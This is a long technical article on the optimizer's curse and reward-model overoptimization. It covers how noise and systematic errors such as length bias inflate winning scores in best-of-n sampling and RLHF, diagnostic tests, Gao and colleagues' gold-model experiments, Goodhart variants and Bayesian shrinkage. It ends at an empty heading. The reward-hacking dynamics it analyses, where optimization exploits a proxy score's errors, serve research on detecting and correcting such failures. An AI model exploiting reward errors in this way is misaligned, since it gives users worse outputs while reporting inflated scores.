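In Arbuzov's example, ten bidders at an auction estimate the value of the same item, and the highest estimate wins. The standard deviations of their errors range from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the auctions, and the most precise bidder wins 0.85%. A bidder who knew the value exactly would win only if the other nine all guessed too low, which happens once in 512 auctions. The average overestimate also grows with the winner's noise, from 0.30 when the most precise bidder wins to 1.41 when the noisiest does. The same figures would apply if a reward model scored ten equally good responses with those ten levels of accuracy.

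School rankings show a similar pattern. Arbuzov cites Wainer's finding that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected from their share of all schools. A few unusually strong or weak pupils can shift the average of a small school but hardly affect that of a large one, so small schools are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings.

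For a reward model, the equivalent of a small school is a kind of response that rarely appeared in the training comparisons. Choosing the highest score therefore favours the responses on which the model is most likely to have overfitted.

Unequal noise also matters for overoptimization because it can make the winner's expected true value eventually fall as n increases, even if every error averages zero. When all errors are normal and equally spread, that value can only rise, since it is reliability times a number that grows with n. Arbuzov points out that this model therefore can't produce the later fall in true value that Gao and colleagues observed.

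Suppose the true values of responses have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly, but its errors on the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of four responses has a true value about 1.0 above average, and the highest-scoring of 50 has one about 1.85 above average. Among 1,000 responses, about ten have badly wrong scores, and one of those ten nearly always scores highest. The highest score then averages about 15, but the true value of that response is only about 0.2 above average.

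The option with the highest score is not always the best choice when some scores are much noisier than others. A developer who knew which scores were noisy could shrink those more, which would often change the winner.

### Errors that all options share

An error that raises every option's score by the same amount can't change which option scores highest. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing several plans for developing an oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the company may well still rank them correctly.

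They illustrate how correlation between errors affects disappointment with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and the winner is then overrated. If the errors always match, both options are overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the winner's error averages zero. Negative correlation increases the disappointment. If one option is overrated whenever the other is underrated, the winner is always overrated.

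When options are equally good and each pair of errors has the same positive correlation, only the unshared part of the error contributes to selection:

expected disappointment = standard deviation of errors × √(1 − correlation) × expected maximum

A correlation of 0.75 halves the disappointment. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.42.

Reward models probably have a lot of shared error, because their training usually doesn't penalize it. Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two scores. A model can therefore add five points to every response to a medical question and none to responses about cooking without raising its training loss.

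A reward model error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally does no harm in best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. It can do harm if a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth for further training. For example, if the reward model scores medical answers five points too high and cooking answers correctly, the error affects which responses the developer keeps.

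A shared error that doesn't average zero also biases the winning score, but no more than it biases the score of a response picked at random, so it isn't part of the optimizer's curse.

### Errors that stay with one option

Both noise and systematic error can cause the optimizer's curse. The winner is the option with the highest total score, so any error that differs between the options can decide which one wins, whether or not it would recur with new comparisons. The error variance in the formula is the combined variance of both kinds of error.

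Arbuzov works this out for a leaderboard on which a jury of AI judges scores 20 equally good language models. Each judge has lasting preferences for particular models, perhaps because it likes their style, and also makes random errors that change from one judgment to the next. Let s be the standard deviation of a judge's lasting preferences across models, e the standard deviation of the random errors, ρ the correlation between different judges' preferences, and k the number of judges. Then the top model's average score is too high by

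expected maximum × √(s²ρ + [s²(1 − ρ) + e²] / k)

Adding judges shrinks everything inside the square brackets but leaves s²ρ, the part of their preferences that the judges share. With s = 0.5 and e = 1, a single judge overrates the top model by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce this to 0.66. If their preferences have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges can bring it below 0.89. If a judge is equally generous to every model, that generosity does not affect these figures, because it adds the same error to every model's score.

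A reward model's lasting errors bias its score for a particular response, so the proof for unbiased scores does not apply to that response alone. If the model always scores the best answer to some prompt too low, disappointment on that prompt is not guaranteed. Over many prompts, however, the model's systematic errors will sometimes raise the best answer's score and sometimes lower it. As long as these errors average zero for the best answers, the proof holds for the average over prompts. It can fail if, for instance, the model scores long responses too high and the best ones tend to be short.

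Suppose a reward model favors longer responses, and it scores 16 responses to a prompt that are equally good but differ in length. Length shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, and noise shifts them with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the total error has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score is too high by 1.77, with 0.64 due to length and 1.13 due to noise. The winning response is also longer than the average response, by 1.06 standard deviations.

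If the developer collects enough new comparisons to eliminate the noise, the overestimate falls from 1.77 to 1.06, and the remaining error comes entirely from length. But the longest response now wins every time, so the winner's length rises from 1.06 to 1.77 standard deviations above average.

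## Testing which failure a reward model has

A developer can use four tests to find out why a winning score was too high. Two examine the reward model's fit, and their results don't depend on whether anyone uses the scores to select outputs. The other two examine the selected outputs.

### Tests of the fit

The easiest test is to compare the loss on the training comparisons with the loss on held-out ones. If the held-out loss is much higher and rises as training continues, the model is overfitting. The gap alone is weaker evidence, because a good model can also have a wide gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that modern neural networks usually perform best on new data when they fit their training data perfectly.

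If both losses are high, the model may be too simple to capture people's preferences, or the judges may disagree with each other. To find out which, the developer can ask several people to judge the same pairs. A model that is too simple will misjudge many pairs on which everyone agrees.

The next test measures noise directly. The developer collects a fresh set of comparisons of the same kind and size, trains another model on them in the same way, and has both models score the same outputs. An output's two scores share its true value and its systematic error, so any difference between them is noise. The noise in one model is independent of the noise in the other, so their variances add, and

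noise variance = ½ × variance of the difference between the two scores

Each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the developer should first subtract the model's average score for each prompt. If the differences between the models' scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, their variance is 2 and the noise variance is half that, or 1.

A developer who can't afford new comparisons can train one model on each half of the existing ones. Each will be noisier than a model trained on all of them, with about twice the noise variance if that variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Training two models on the same data with different random seeds isn't enough, because both would learn the same chance patterns.

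The outputs whose scores move the most are worth examining alongside the average movement. They usually belong to kinds of response that the comparisons hardly cover.

Stable scores can still be wrong, because retraining doesn't reveal systematic error such as a bias towards length.

### Tests of the choice

To test the effect of selection, the developer has the language model write 64 responses to each of, say, 500 prompts, then picks the highest-scoring response from sets of n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. New judges who can't see the scores compare each chosen response with a random response to the same prompt. At n = 1 the chosen response is also random, so the developer can measure both scores and true values relative to their averages at n = 1.

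The Bradley-Terry formula converts the judges' verdicts back into points. A lead of 2.5 points predicts a win rate of 92%. If the chosen responses win only 78% of the time, their real lead is about 1.25 points, ignoring variation between prompts and between opponents. With 500 prompts, chance typically moves such a win rate by about two percentage points, so the gap between 92% and 78% is easy to detect.

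A gap that widens with n can be harmless. If every score is twice as large as it should be, so is every winner's lead, but the model still picks the right response each time. Judges can check for this by comparing the winners with responses that scored just below them.

Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the developer can evaluate all 64 responses cheaply. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the fact that one such pool gives the result for every n up to its size. Put K responses in order of score, with rank 1 the lowest. The response with rank j is the best of n random draws with probability

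C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of 64 with n = 16, the top response wins 25% of the time and the next one 19%. Weighting every response's true value by its probability gives the expected true value of the winner.

For the last test, the model trained on separate comparisons scores the chosen responses again. This second model played no part in the choice, so its noise doesn't favor the winners. On average, therefore,

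first model's score − second model's score = overestimate due to noise

second model's score − true value = overestimate due to systematic error

Fresh human judgment is still necessary for the second line, because a second model can share the first one's errors.

Anthropic used a version of this test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers trained separate reward models on two halves of their comparison data, optimized policies against the models from one half, and scored the results with the models from the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the model that had not guided the training gave the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The researchers warned that models from the two halves might share weaknesses, and called human comparisons of policy snapshots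 the more rigorous test.

### Reading the results

| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Held-out loss is well above training loss and rising, and scores move a lot after retraining | Overfitting, whether or not anyone selects by score |
| The winner's score exceeds its true value by more as n grows, and a second model's score is close to the true value | Optimizer's curse, caused mainly by noise |
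| The same widening gap, but a second model also scores the winner too high | Optimizer's curse, caused largely by systematic error |
| The winner's true value rises with n, but more slowly than its score | Selection still helps, although the score exaggerates the gain |
| The winner's true value rises and then falls | The model is much less accurate about its highest-scoring outputs than about the rest |
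| The winner's true value falls from the start | High scores go with poor outputs on these prompts |

Several of these can hold at once. For example, the responses an overfit model scores highest will usually also lose much of their lead when re-scored. Selecting by imperfect scores nearly always causes some optimizer's curse, so the useful question is how large it is and which kind of error contributes to it.

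### A worked example

Suppose again that true values and errors are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1, and that the retraining test shows all of this error is noise. The developer then collects more comparisons and reduces the error variance to 0.25. This takes four times as many comparisons in total if noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

| n | Score of winner, error variance 1 | True value of winner, error variance 1 | Score of winner, error variance 0.25 | True value of winner, error variance 0.25 |
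|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.62 | 2.10 |

At n = 16, repairing the fit raises the winner's true value from 1.25 to 1.58 and cuts the overestimate from 1.25 to 0.39, so the user gets a better answer with a lower score. Some overestimate remains because the repaired reward model still makes errors. A perfect reward model would select a response worth 1.77, so the repair reduces expected regret from 0.52 to 0.19.

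The developer could instead have kept the noisy model and raised n from 16 to 64. The winner would then be worth 1.66, slightly more than under the repaired model at n = 16, but its score would be 3.31, about twice its true value. Extra samples may be the cheaper choice for someone who only wants good answers, but they make the scores more misleading if they are reported as a measure of progress.

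Now suppose that half of the original error variance came from noise and half from a lasting bias. Quadrupling the training data now reduces the error variance only to 0.625. The winner of 16 then scores 2.25 and has a true value of 1.39.

The tests would have revealed this in advance. Retraining would have given a noise variance estimate of 0.5 instead of 1. Re-scoring with the second model would have lowered the original winner's score from 2.50 to about 1.87, revealing only half of the overestimate, since judges scored it at 1.25.

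### The experiment that established overoptimization

Paying human judges to measure how true value changes across thousands of settings of n is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which OpenAI had built earlier, as the true values.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth to measure loss. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each. The labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, so they contained no random errors. Any noise in the smaller models came from which responses were in the data and from training.

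They set a common zero and rescaled each smaller model's scores to minimize loss on held-out comparisons. This rescaling removes the harmless kind of gap described above.

At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score, and then it fell. Two simple formulas fitted the pattern. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

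In both, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or n of about 150. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

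Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula still predicted the gold score well over the larger range. Neither formula satisfactorily fitted the scores of the smaller models.

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size and only β changed, so a larger reward model mainly made the decline later and more gradual.

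The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. When they plotted gold score against the smaller model's score instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

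These curves are averages over many prompts. Testing only a handful of prompts reveals little, because results for single prompts are far less regular. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among n = 10 answers, and the gold score was 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the top answer was one about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 from the small model and −0.34 from the gold model. At n = 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

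**More data or more passes.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. To find out whether they lacked data or just training steps, Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training:

| Training | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| One pass over 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 |
| Four passes over the same 2,000 | 0.684 |
| One pass over 8,000 comparisons | 0.655 |

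A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. Four passes over the data take as many training steps as one pass over four times as much data. The additional passes left the gold score after optimization unchanged, while the additional data raised it substantially, so the models had been limited by a lack of information rather than too little training.

The extra passes slightly lowered held-out loss, so this case lacks the usual sign of overfitting. A developer can therefore rule out harm from repeated passes and still have a noisy reward model, which only new comparisons will improve.

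The gold model is also the experiment's main limitation. It belongs to the same model family as the ones under test, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its scores can differ from what people want. Errors the gold model shares with the smaller models never appear in the curves.

### What a decline rules out

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four effects, two of which are relevant to these tests.

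A regressional effect occurs when a score is imperfectly correlated with true value, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. This is the same mechanism as the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. An extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches outputs unlike those on which the correlation held. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length in answers so long that adding more doesn't help.

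*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The regressional effect is easier to deal with because a developer can use ordinary outputs to estimate how far the highest-scoring output will fall short of its score. Ordinary outputs are of little use for predicting an extremal effect.

Gao and colleagues used this distinction to interpret their curves. When true values and errors are normal and independent, expected true value rises with the score at a rate equal to the score's reliability, which is never negative. Noise of this kind slows the gains but can't reverse them, so the fall in the gold score must have had another cause. They expected that cause to be mainly the extremal effect, which they linked to β.

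The argument requires errors to be independent of true value and either normal or confined to a very small range. Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. When true values are bounded, independent errors can't cause a decline if the logarithm of their density is concave, so that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. This holds for any distribution of true values within the bounds.

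The argument fails for heavy-tailed errors, in which very large mistakes are more common than that, even when the errors are independent of true value. It also fails for mixtures, like the earlier example in which 1% of the scores were very unreliable.

It also fails if poor outputs have the noisiest scores. An extreme score then probably belongs to a poor output with a large positive error, because a good output seldom gets an error of that size. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with normally distributed errors of this kind, the true value of the selected output fell below that of a random choice as n grew. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

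Errors can also be correlated with true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where both are normal. Let V be the variance of true value, E the variance of the errors and C their covariance. As the score becomes large, each extra point of it brings

(V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

points of true value. With C = 0 this is just the reliability. It is positive whenever true values vary more than errors. But with V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5 it is −0.25, so higher scores mean worse outputs. In the normal case the same fraction applies at every score, so the harm begins with the very first selection. It therefore can't explain the curves of Gao and colleagues, which rise before they fall.

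A decline after an initial rise thus rules out well-behaved noise, but it doesn't prove that the error is systematic. Re-scoring the late winners with a second model helps to tell which kind of error it is. If a few very noisy scores caused the decline, the second model will usually give those winners much lower scores. If both models have learned the same rule and are applying it where it fails, their scores will agree, and only judges' ratings will reveal the problem.

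The two effects don't separate perfectly. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers replied that only the part of the regressional effect caused by well-behaved noise can be cleanly separated out. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect isn't what Goodhart's law was originally about. Goodhart described a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, but under well-behaved noise the relation between score and true value doesn't change.

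### Why a low held-out loss is not enough

Held-out loss is an average over ordinary comparisons, but selection depends on the few outputs with the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 64 responses is in the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. Reward models tend to be less accurate there. Anthropic's researchers kept only comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. Good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contain fewer of them.

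The mismatch between average error and regret that Fluri and colleagues explained also occurs in practice. *CriticHack* (2026) found a case in a reward model that scores robots' behavior from images. The model performed well on average but poorly on one subset of cases, and optimization made that subset more common.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes reward models that simply approve or reject each answer. Let q be the share of answers that the model approves. If it picks at random among the approved answers, or among all of them when it approves none, then the chance that the chosen answer is correct is

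[1 − (1 − q)^n] × (share of approved answers that are correct) + (1 − q)^n × (share of rejected answers that are correct)

Suppose 10% of a language model's answers are correct. A lenient reward model approves all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. A strict one approves no wrong answers but rejects 45% of the correct ones. Each misclassifies 4.5% of all answers.

| n | Correct choices, lenient model | Correct choices, strict model |
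|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 61% |
| 64 | 69% | 97% |

At n = 16 the two models look equally good. With more samples, a correct answer that the strict model accepts eventually turns up, but the lenient model can never do better than 69%, because 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Experiments differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts downstream performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies optimized against it. But Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that accuracy on their benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

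Part of the difference may come from which prompts researchers use to measure accuracy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public benchmark predicted which reward model would train the best policy much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in that training. Gao and colleagues reported what they called weak evidence in favor of held-out loss. Their reward models with equal loss tended to withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

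Gui and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison, testing 13 trained reward models on five sets of problems with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on one set of programming problems, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct answers was highest when choosing the best of two responses, and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when choosing the best of 32. Three other models lowered the share of correct answers from the start. With the worst of them, choosing the best of 32 gave a share 17 percentage points lower than choosing at random.

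They then checked whether this test could predict, from half of the prompts, when a smaller n would give better results on the other half. The test ranked a case where a smaller n helped above one where it didn't 98% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary ranking accuracy. A smaller n helped in only nine of the 130 cases, so this difference isn't meaningful. A developer whose reward model has good ranking accuracy on the right prompts is probably safe at moderate n, and the test of the top scores is mainly useful for showing the n at which results start to get worse.

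A test's results may not hold under stronger selection than the test used. Suppose a reward model is badly wrong about the top 0.1% of its score range. The highest-scoring of 64 samples falls in that range only 6% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. A developer who plans to use best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, or to train a policy for a long time, can't rely on results from n = 64.

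### Is overfitting itself an optimizer's curse?

One objection to this procedure is that it tests for the same thing twice, because training is also a form of selection. The options are all the possible settings of the reward model's parameters, the estimate is how well each setting fits the training comparisons, and training picks the setting that fits best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe supervised learning in these terms and regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

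The mathematics supports them. Let "fitted" be the parameters that training selects and "best" the ones with the lowest expected loss on new comparisons. If training finds the minimum, then on average

training loss(fitted) ≤ training loss(best) = new loss(best) ≤ new loss(fitted)

This is the same proof as for unbiased scores, with losses in place of values. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions fitted to data, calls it the optimizer's curse, and notes its relation to overfitting in machine learning.

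The objection is right about the mechanism, but there are still two selections that can go wrong separately. Training chooses parameters using comparisons, and the reward model's scores are then used to choose outputs. The disappointment from the first selection is the difference between held-out and training loss, while the disappointment from the second is the difference between the winning output's score and its true value.

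A reward model that scores responses only by length can have a single parameter, the number of points per extra word. After training on 100,000 comparisons, its held-out loss should exceed its training loss by only about 0.00001, according to a standard approximation by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, so it has essentially no overfitting. But it will always choose the longest response. If extra length stops helping beyond some point, that response's score will be too high, and the error will grow with n, the number of responses the model chooses from.

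The two selections, of parameters and of outputs, also need different evidence. Held-out comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the reward model's loss because they weren't used to choose its parameters. But they don't correct the score of a chosen output, which is biased upward because the same score was used to choose that output. In the worked example, raising n from 16 to 64 increases the overestimate from 1.25 to about 1.7, even though the reward model's parameters don't change.

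## Shrinking the scores toward a prior

A developer who has just scored 16 responses also knows from earlier responses roughly how good this language model's answers tend to be. A score far above that range is probably too high. Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayes' rule to combine the scores with this prior knowledge before choosing, which they called "disciplined skepticism".

### The correction in the normal case

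Bayes' rule needs a prior and a noise model. The prior describes how true values are distributed before anyone sees a score. Suppose it is normal, with mean m and variance V. The noise model describes how scores scatter around a given true value. Suppose the errors are also normal, with mean zero and variance E.

For a response with score s, the probability of a true value t is then proportional to

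e^(−(t − m)² / 2V) × e^(−(s − t)² / 2E)

The first factor is small for true values far from the prior mean, and the second is small for true values far from the score. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where

(t − m) / V = (s − t) / E

Solving for t gives the posterior mean, which is the expected true value once the score is known:

posterior mean = w × s + (1 − w) × m, where w = V / (V + E)

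The weight w is the reliability of the score. If V and E are both 1, w is one half, and a score of 2.50 in a population with mean 0 shrinks to 1.25. In the earlier example with those variances, the highest-scoring of 16 responses had an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25.

### Why no disappointment remains

Suppose the developer replaces every score with its posterior mean and picks the highest. The scores determine the winner, and the winner's expected true value given those scores is its posterior mean by definition. Expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so also on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof. It doesn't depend on picking the highest, so a developer who always picked the third-highest posterior mean wouldn't be disappointed on average either.

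This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that unbiased scores can't have negative expected disappointment and usually have a positive one, because posterior means aren't unbiased in that sense. If w is one half and the prior mean is 0, responses with a true value of exactly 2 have raw scores that average 2 but posterior means that average only 1. Responses that scored exactly 2, however, have true values that average 1, which is their posterior mean. The developer sees scores and not true values, so accuracy for a given score is what matters when choosing.

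The same source also proves that no other rule for choosing from these scores can achieve a higher average true value or a lower expected regret than picking the response with the highest posterior mean. The average true value of any rule's picks equals their average posterior mean, which is greatest when the rule always picks the response with the highest posterior mean.

The posterior must account for every relevant score, including those the developer discarded. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains this for A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users. If the company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, the posterior for each launched change needs no further adjustment. The posterior does need adjustment if the company tests a single change many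 times and keeps only the good results.

Scoring one response with four equally noisy reward models and keeping the highest is a case of the second kind. With V and E both 1, the highest score is too high by 1.03 on average, and halving it still leaves an overestimate of about 0.5. The developer should average the four scores first, which cuts the error variance to 0.25, and then shrink the average with a weight of 0.8.

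### When the winner changes

If every response has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage lowers every above-average score in proportion to its distance from the average and keeps the ranking. Best-of-n therefore returns the same response, with the same regret but a less inflated score. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in a 2026 blog post on the optimizer's curse that the optimizer's decisions aren't necessarily bad, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic.

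Reinforcement learning does respond to uniform shrinkage because it uses the size of the gaps between scores. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 1, a two-point lead multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4 before the scores are halved and by 2.7 afterward.

With unequal noise, shrinkage can reverse the ranking. Here the prior has mean 0 and variance 1:

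| Response | Score | Error variance | Weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.2 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better response with probability 76%. A would need a score above 4.8 to overtake it.

Shrinking can greatly improve the selected response. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the reward model scored 99% of them perfectly and made errors with a standard deviation of 10 on the rest, so the highest-scoring response was worth only about 0.2. If the developer knows which scores are noisy, shrinking gives those scores a weight of about 0.01. The highest-scoring response is then one of the accurately scored ones and is worth about 3.2.

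A developer who knows that 1% of the scores are this noisy, but not which ones, can still do better than picking the highest. A score of 3 probably belongs to a good response that the model scored correctly, and its posterior mean is 2.8. A score of 4 is so rare among accurate scores that it is more likely to be an error, so its posterior mean is 1.1, and the posterior mean for a score of 15 is 0.15. Shrinkage can therefore reverse the ranking when errors aren't normally distributed, even if every response has the same prior and noise model.

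### Estimating the prior from the options

The prior can be estimated from the options' scores. Their average is an estimate of m. The scores vary both because true values differ and because of noise, so subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of V. If the result is negative, V is set to zero. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, gives a small example to try shrinkage on. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of the number of coins inside. One estimate, 50, is exact. The commenter made the other nine by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number of coins, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

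The nine noisy estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone contribute a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact box. Choosing the exact box is right, since each of the nine noisy boxes held 45 coins.

The variance estimate was also lucky. With nine boxes, chance typically moves the estimate by nearly half, and if it had come out that much higher, the box marked 60 would have stayed above 50 and won.

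Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe the same weakness when there are few options, and a second one when one option is far better than the rest, because shrinkage then pulls a true winner toward the average. They compared corrections in simulated A/B tests. When the two versions were equally good, they recommended empirical Bayes for keeping the squared error in the winner's estimated value small. When one version was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best. They again recommended empirical Bayes for squared error in simulations calibrated to a commercial testing platform, where many changes have little or no effect. None of the corrections reduced regret more than picking the highest raw average did.

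For best-of-n, a developer can estimate V more accurately by pooling prompts. If true values and errors each have a variance of 1, an estimate of V from 16 responses to one prompt is typically off by about 0.7. Pooling 500 such prompts reduces this to about 0.03, but it hides real differences between prompts, because response quality varies much more on some prompts than on others.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats m and V as uncertain and gives them priors of their own, so each prompt gets its own estimate, but one that leans on the other prompts when its own evidence is thin. In the version that Smith and Winkler suggested, scores shrink toward a mixture of a general prior mean and the average of the scores at hand. If U is the variance of the developer's uncertainty about m, the average of n scores gets a weight of

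U / (U + (V + E)/n)

in that mixture. With all three variances at 1, this is 0.67 for four responses and 0.89 for 16.

Gelman points out that his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu also used a hierarchical model, independently of Smith and Winkler. That paper also tested a second fix, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst takes the estimates as the true values, adds simulated noise, picks the winner and records how much its new estimate exceeds its original one. The analyst repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's estimate. The subtraction can't change which option wins. It also removes too little when options are nearly equal, because the simulation includes chance gaps between the estimates as if they were real. For two equally good options with an error variance of 1, the average overestimate is 0.56, but the average subtraction is only 0.40.

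Developers of AI systems have begun to use empirical Bayes on their own results. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts through repeated experiments, keeps promising prompt changes at each cycle. Chaining the measured gains gave a 29.4% improvement, which the paper calls optimistically biased. To correct for this, the paper fits one prior to all the candidate changes and shrinks each winner's gain toward the prior mean. The noise had a larger standard deviation than the estimated true gains, so each winning gain moved more than halfway to that mean.

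### Options of different kinds

A single prior is appropriate only if the developer has nothing but the scores to tell the options apart. Suppose responses that cite a source have true values averaging 1, responses without one average −1, and V and E are both 1 in each class. A response that cites a source and scores 1.2 has a posterior mean of 1.1. A response that cites no source and scores 1.8 has a posterior mean of only 0.4. The ranking reverses even though the noise is equal, because the two scores shrink toward different means.

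The danger is that a class may have low scores only because the reward model is biased against it. Arbuzov works out what such a bias does when scores raise one group by b and lower another by b, while the two groups are equally good on average. Among candidates with the same score, those from the penalized group are better by

2b × reliability

With b at 0.6 and a reliability of one half, the gap between the two candidates is 0.6. A common prior scores them as equal. Fitting a separate prior to each class's scores does worse, because it counts the bias as a real difference between the classes and places the better candidate 0.6 behind. A developer therefore needs human judgments of whether the classes really differ before giving each class its own prior mean.

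### Whether to trust extreme scores

Fixed shrinkage takes the same fraction off every score's distance from the prior mean. If a few options really are outstanding, this takes too much off them. The hybrid method that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta estimates a general variance V from past experiments and then adjusts it for each new one. With a prior mean of zero, an experiment with estimate s gets a prior variance of

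(s² + V) / 4

A large estimate thus increases its own prior variance and shrinks less. With V and E both 1:

| Raw estimate | After fixed shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.62 |

In simulations with the right prior, fixed shrinkage did best, and its errors for selected experiments were centered on zero. It did worse when the prior mean was wrong, and it was worse than no correction when true effects had heavy enough tails. Hybrid shrinkage was more robust in both cases.

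Mudd and colleagues then checked the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with no correction, fixed shrinkage reduced the average gap between the estimate and the repeat result by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. The repeat results are noisy too, so these figures understate the improvement in accuracy. However, in an earlier version of the article, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that the uncorrected 90% intervals covered 92% of the repeat results, so the winner's curse can't have been severe in this collection.

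Using the hybrid method on reward models would be risky. The method limits how much it shrinks extreme estimates because it assumes that extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. That may be reasonable for large randomized experiments, where averaging over many users keeps errors close to normal, but a reward model's most extreme scores may be its worst mistakes. In the example where 1% of the scores are very noisy, the average error variance is 1. Hybrid shrinkage with that variance would lower a score of 15 only to 14.7, while the correct posterior mean is 0.15.

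### Recalibrating a reward model

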